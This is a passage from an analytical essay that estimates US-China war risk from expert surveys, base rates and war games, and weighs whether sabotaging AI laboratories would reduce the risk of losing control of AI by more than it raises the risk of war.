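Expert surveys give some evidence about the risk of war without further disruption, though the best-known ones ask about Taiwan or about crises in general. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed 447 strategists and forecasting specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025. Roughly half were American citizens. Seventy per cent of respondents believed China would try to take Taiwan by force by 2036, up from 65 per cent a year earlier and 50 per cent the year before that, according to TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036*. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reports that 40 per cent expected another world war.

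These percentages show how many respondents expect an attack, not how likely they think it is. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* reports that 65 per cent of respondents to the previous year's survey "somewhat or strongly agreed" that China would try to retake Taiwan by force within a decade, while 24 per cent disagreed. Someone who thinks an attack slightly more likely than not and someone who is certain of it both count as agreeing. If the 70 per cent in the latest survey put the chance at 60 per cent on average, and everyone else put it at 20 per cent, the group's average forecast would be 48 per cent. If the United States had a 50 per cent chance of joining such a war, the chance of a US-China war over Taiwan would be 24 per cent.

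Even 24 per cent may be too high, because the respondents were not a random sample of experts and were generally pessimistic. Nearly two-thirds of them expected the world to be worse off in 2036 than it is today.

The Council on Foreign Relations asks experts each year which conflicts are likely in the next twelve months. For 2026, respondents gave a crisis between China and Taiwan a 50 per cent chance or higher. They said the same of 28 of the 30 scenarios on the list, so at least 14 of those 28 should happen on average if the experts are well calibrated. Because they rated almost every scenario as likely, the survey gives little help in judging Taiwan in particular. A crisis can also pass without war, as the one in 1995 and 1996 did.

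US officials consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, 1 October 2026). Delays in military preparations and an anti-corruption campaign have made China's forces less ready, and Beijing hopes for a favourable result in Taiwan's 2028 election. It may consider force later if the independence-leaning Democratic Progressive Party wins again. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, likewise argues that many observers exaggerate the danger and that talk of a 2027 invasion causes needless panic. Both are consistent with the Atlantic Council survey, which covers ten years, most of them after the 2028 election.

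A cruder estimate comes from history. The United States and China have not fought each other in the 62 years since China tested its first nuclear bomb. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has not yet happened. After n years without a war, the chance of at least one in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1).

For the next ten years, this gives a probability of 10/73, or about 14 per cent. The rule considers only the number of peaceful years, so it ignores other evidence, such as the strong reasons nuclear powers have not to fight. Someone who started out thinking such wars were rare would get a lower figure.

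Most of this evidence is consistent with a baseline risk of roughly 5 to 25 per cent over ten years. The range is wide because converting even the experts' answers into probabilities requires several assumptions.

The surveys are less useful for estimating the effect of disruption. *Surveying the Experts*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), asked American experts in December 2025 how China views the United States. About half chose "strategic competitor" and almost as many chose "adversary". Leaders who see the United States as an adversary are more likely to read sabotage as the start of something worse, so the answers suggest a higher f, but we can't derive a value for f from them.

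A researcher could ask forecasters how likely war is if the United States sabotages Chinese data centres by 2030, and how likely it is if the United States does not. But the difference between the answers would probably be larger than the effect of sabotage, because governments are more likely to attempt sabotage when relations are already bad. Suppose relations have a 20 per cent chance of turning hostile, and the chance of war is 10 per cent if they do and 2 per cent if they do not. Suppose also that sabotage happens in half of the hostile cases and never in the others, and has no effect on the chance of war. Accurate forecasters would still answer 10 per cent with sabotage and about 3 per cent without it.

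### What war games can add

War game players, unlike survey respondents, have to make decisions under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which players acted as senior American officials. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted the government's support.

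The players had to judge whether these technical claims were true, how long they had to act, and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who believed in a lasting advantage were more willing to act aggressively, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This suggests that beliefs about AI would influence a real president's advisers at least as much as evidence about China's programme.

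In six runs of the exercise, players who downplayed AI's threat to humanity wanted to hinder China's AI or speed up America's. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The sample is small, but it gives some reason to doubt that fear of losing control of AI would lead officials to choose sabotage. The exercise ended with recommendations to the American president, so it did not test how China would respond.

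RAND ran a companion game, Robot Insurgency, four times, asking players to act as the leading members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to an attack (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). That task is closer to the decision behind f, but four runs are too few to estimate how often officials would choose force.

*Intelligence Rising* covers a longer period, with players running governments and AI companies as AI advances over several simulated years. Avin, Fox and Saeri (2024) drew on three senior facilitators' experience of 43 games. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and avoiding catastrophe usually required international cooperation, though players' agreements were often fragile. Facilitators know the games well, but they also help decide what happens in them, so their views about AI races may have shaped both the outcomes and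 what they remembered.

None of these games measures how destructive a war would be. The closest evidence comes from games about an invasion of Taiwan in which China can use nuclear weapons. The Republic of Agora (2024) reproduces a report on one such series. In twelve games the Chinese team faced defeat on the island, and in seven it recommended using nuclear weapons. Three of those seven ended in a global catastrophe after the American team attacked Chinese cities and other targets of value to society. In two others the American team withdrew. According to the report, nobody can infer the probability of nuclear use from these results, partly because real political leaders might decide differently.

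According to War on the Rocks, wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and players are strongly biased towards action because people who come to play a game want to do something. This bias would make war look more likely than it is. Heath (2023) also argues, in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, that games designed to simulate combat are poor guides to deterrence and escalation, because political decisions depend on different information.

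Even a perfectly realistic war game gives a poor estimate of risk if it is run only a few times. If six runs produce no war, the true chance of war per run could still be as high as 39 per cent, since a game with that chance would produce six peaceful runs about one time in twenty. Researchers would need about 300 runs without a war to show, with the same confidence, that an act of sabotage carries less than a 1 per cent risk of war. Games are more useful for finding routes to war that analysts had not thought of than for estimating how likely each one is.

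### Accepting more war risk to keep control of AI

Some advocates, most explicitly Yudkowsky, would accept a greater risk of war to reduce the risk that humans lose control of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in TIME that a Chinese project close to superintelligence would threaten the United States whether or not Beijing could control it, so they would consider sabotaging it even if there were no risk of losing control.

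RAND has published a mathematical model of the AI race that groups uncontrolled AGI and great-power war together as perceived risks of speeding up. A mutual slowdown could reduce both risks, but disrupting AI development by force may reduce the risk of uncontrolled AGI while increasing the risk of war.

The comparison for Yudkowsky's airstrikes extends to any kind of disruption. Let L be the probability that humanity loses control of AI and dies as a result, q the share of that risk that disruption removes, W the added war risk, and h the harm of a war as a fraction of the harm of human extinction. Disruption does more good than harm if

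qL > hW.

Biddle quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI exterminates humanity at over 10 per cent. This is one person's estimate, and Biddle is sceptical of such predictions, but it can illustrate what a worried advocate believes.

The value of h depends partly on whether a war turns nuclear. Suppose one war in five does and kills a quarter of humanity, for an expected loss of 5 per cent of all people. A war could also make losing control of AI more likely, because both governments would rush it into military use with fewer checks. If this adds 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction, h is about 0.1. Advocates who care most about future generations may give little weight to a nuclear war that humanity survives, but they still have to count the added risk of extinction.

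With L at 10 per cent and the 6.6 points of added war risk from the ten-act campaign, hW is 0.66 points. Disruption must then remove more than 6.6 per cent of the risk of losing control. Whether it would do so depends mainly on which laboratories slow down:

- Suppose Chinese developers account for a fifth of the risk, since they trail American ones, and the delay removes a quarter of their share. Disruption then removes 5 per cent of the risk, or 0.5 points, which is not enough.
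- Suppose American laboratories also slow down because China is no longer close behind, and the delay removes a quarter of the whole risk. Disruption then removes 2.5 points, which is almost four times what it needs to remove.
- Suppose the United States uses a missile strike instead, with the 35 per cent risk of war from the earlier example, and this too prevents 3 points' worth of war from the race. The strike adds 32 points, so hW is 3.2, and even a saving of 2.5 points does not justify it.

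The argument applies at least as well to Chinese sabotage of American developers. Because American developers are ahead, sabotaging them would delay dangerous AI more than sabotaging Chinese ones would. An American who accepts the trade-off for the sake of safety should therefore also accept China sabotaging OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who rejects that conclusion probably wants to preserve the American lead as well as improve safety.

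Anyone who raises L because they expect AI abilities to grow extremely fast should usually raise W as well, so a higher L does not automatically strengthen the case for disruption. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that developers would also be most likely to lose control in that situation. Such rapid growth would also make foreign governments more desperate.

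For the trade-off to favour disruption, someone has to believe nearly all of the following:

1. Losing control of AI is a substantial danger with present methods, and more time would reduce it.
2. The disruption would slow the projects most likely to cause the disaster, or lead their owners to slow them.
3. Researchers would use the extra months to make AI safer. This is doubtful if sabotage drives the target to work in secret and skip safety tests to catch up.
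4. The target would retaliate mildly enough for the added war risk to stay at a few percentage points.
5. No agreement could bring a similar delay at a lower risk of war.

The fifth belief is easy to overlook because advocates tend to compare disruption with an unrestrained race. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Neither government has yet accepted this, so disruption may be available sooner than an agreement. But if sabotage now would make a verified slowdown less likely later, the safety that the slowdown would have provided counts against sabotage. In the example, suppose an agreement would remove half of the risk of losing control, or 5 points, and sabotage lowers the chance of reaching one from 30 to 10 per cent. Sabotage then reduces expected safety by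 1 point, which is more than the expected harm from the added war risk.
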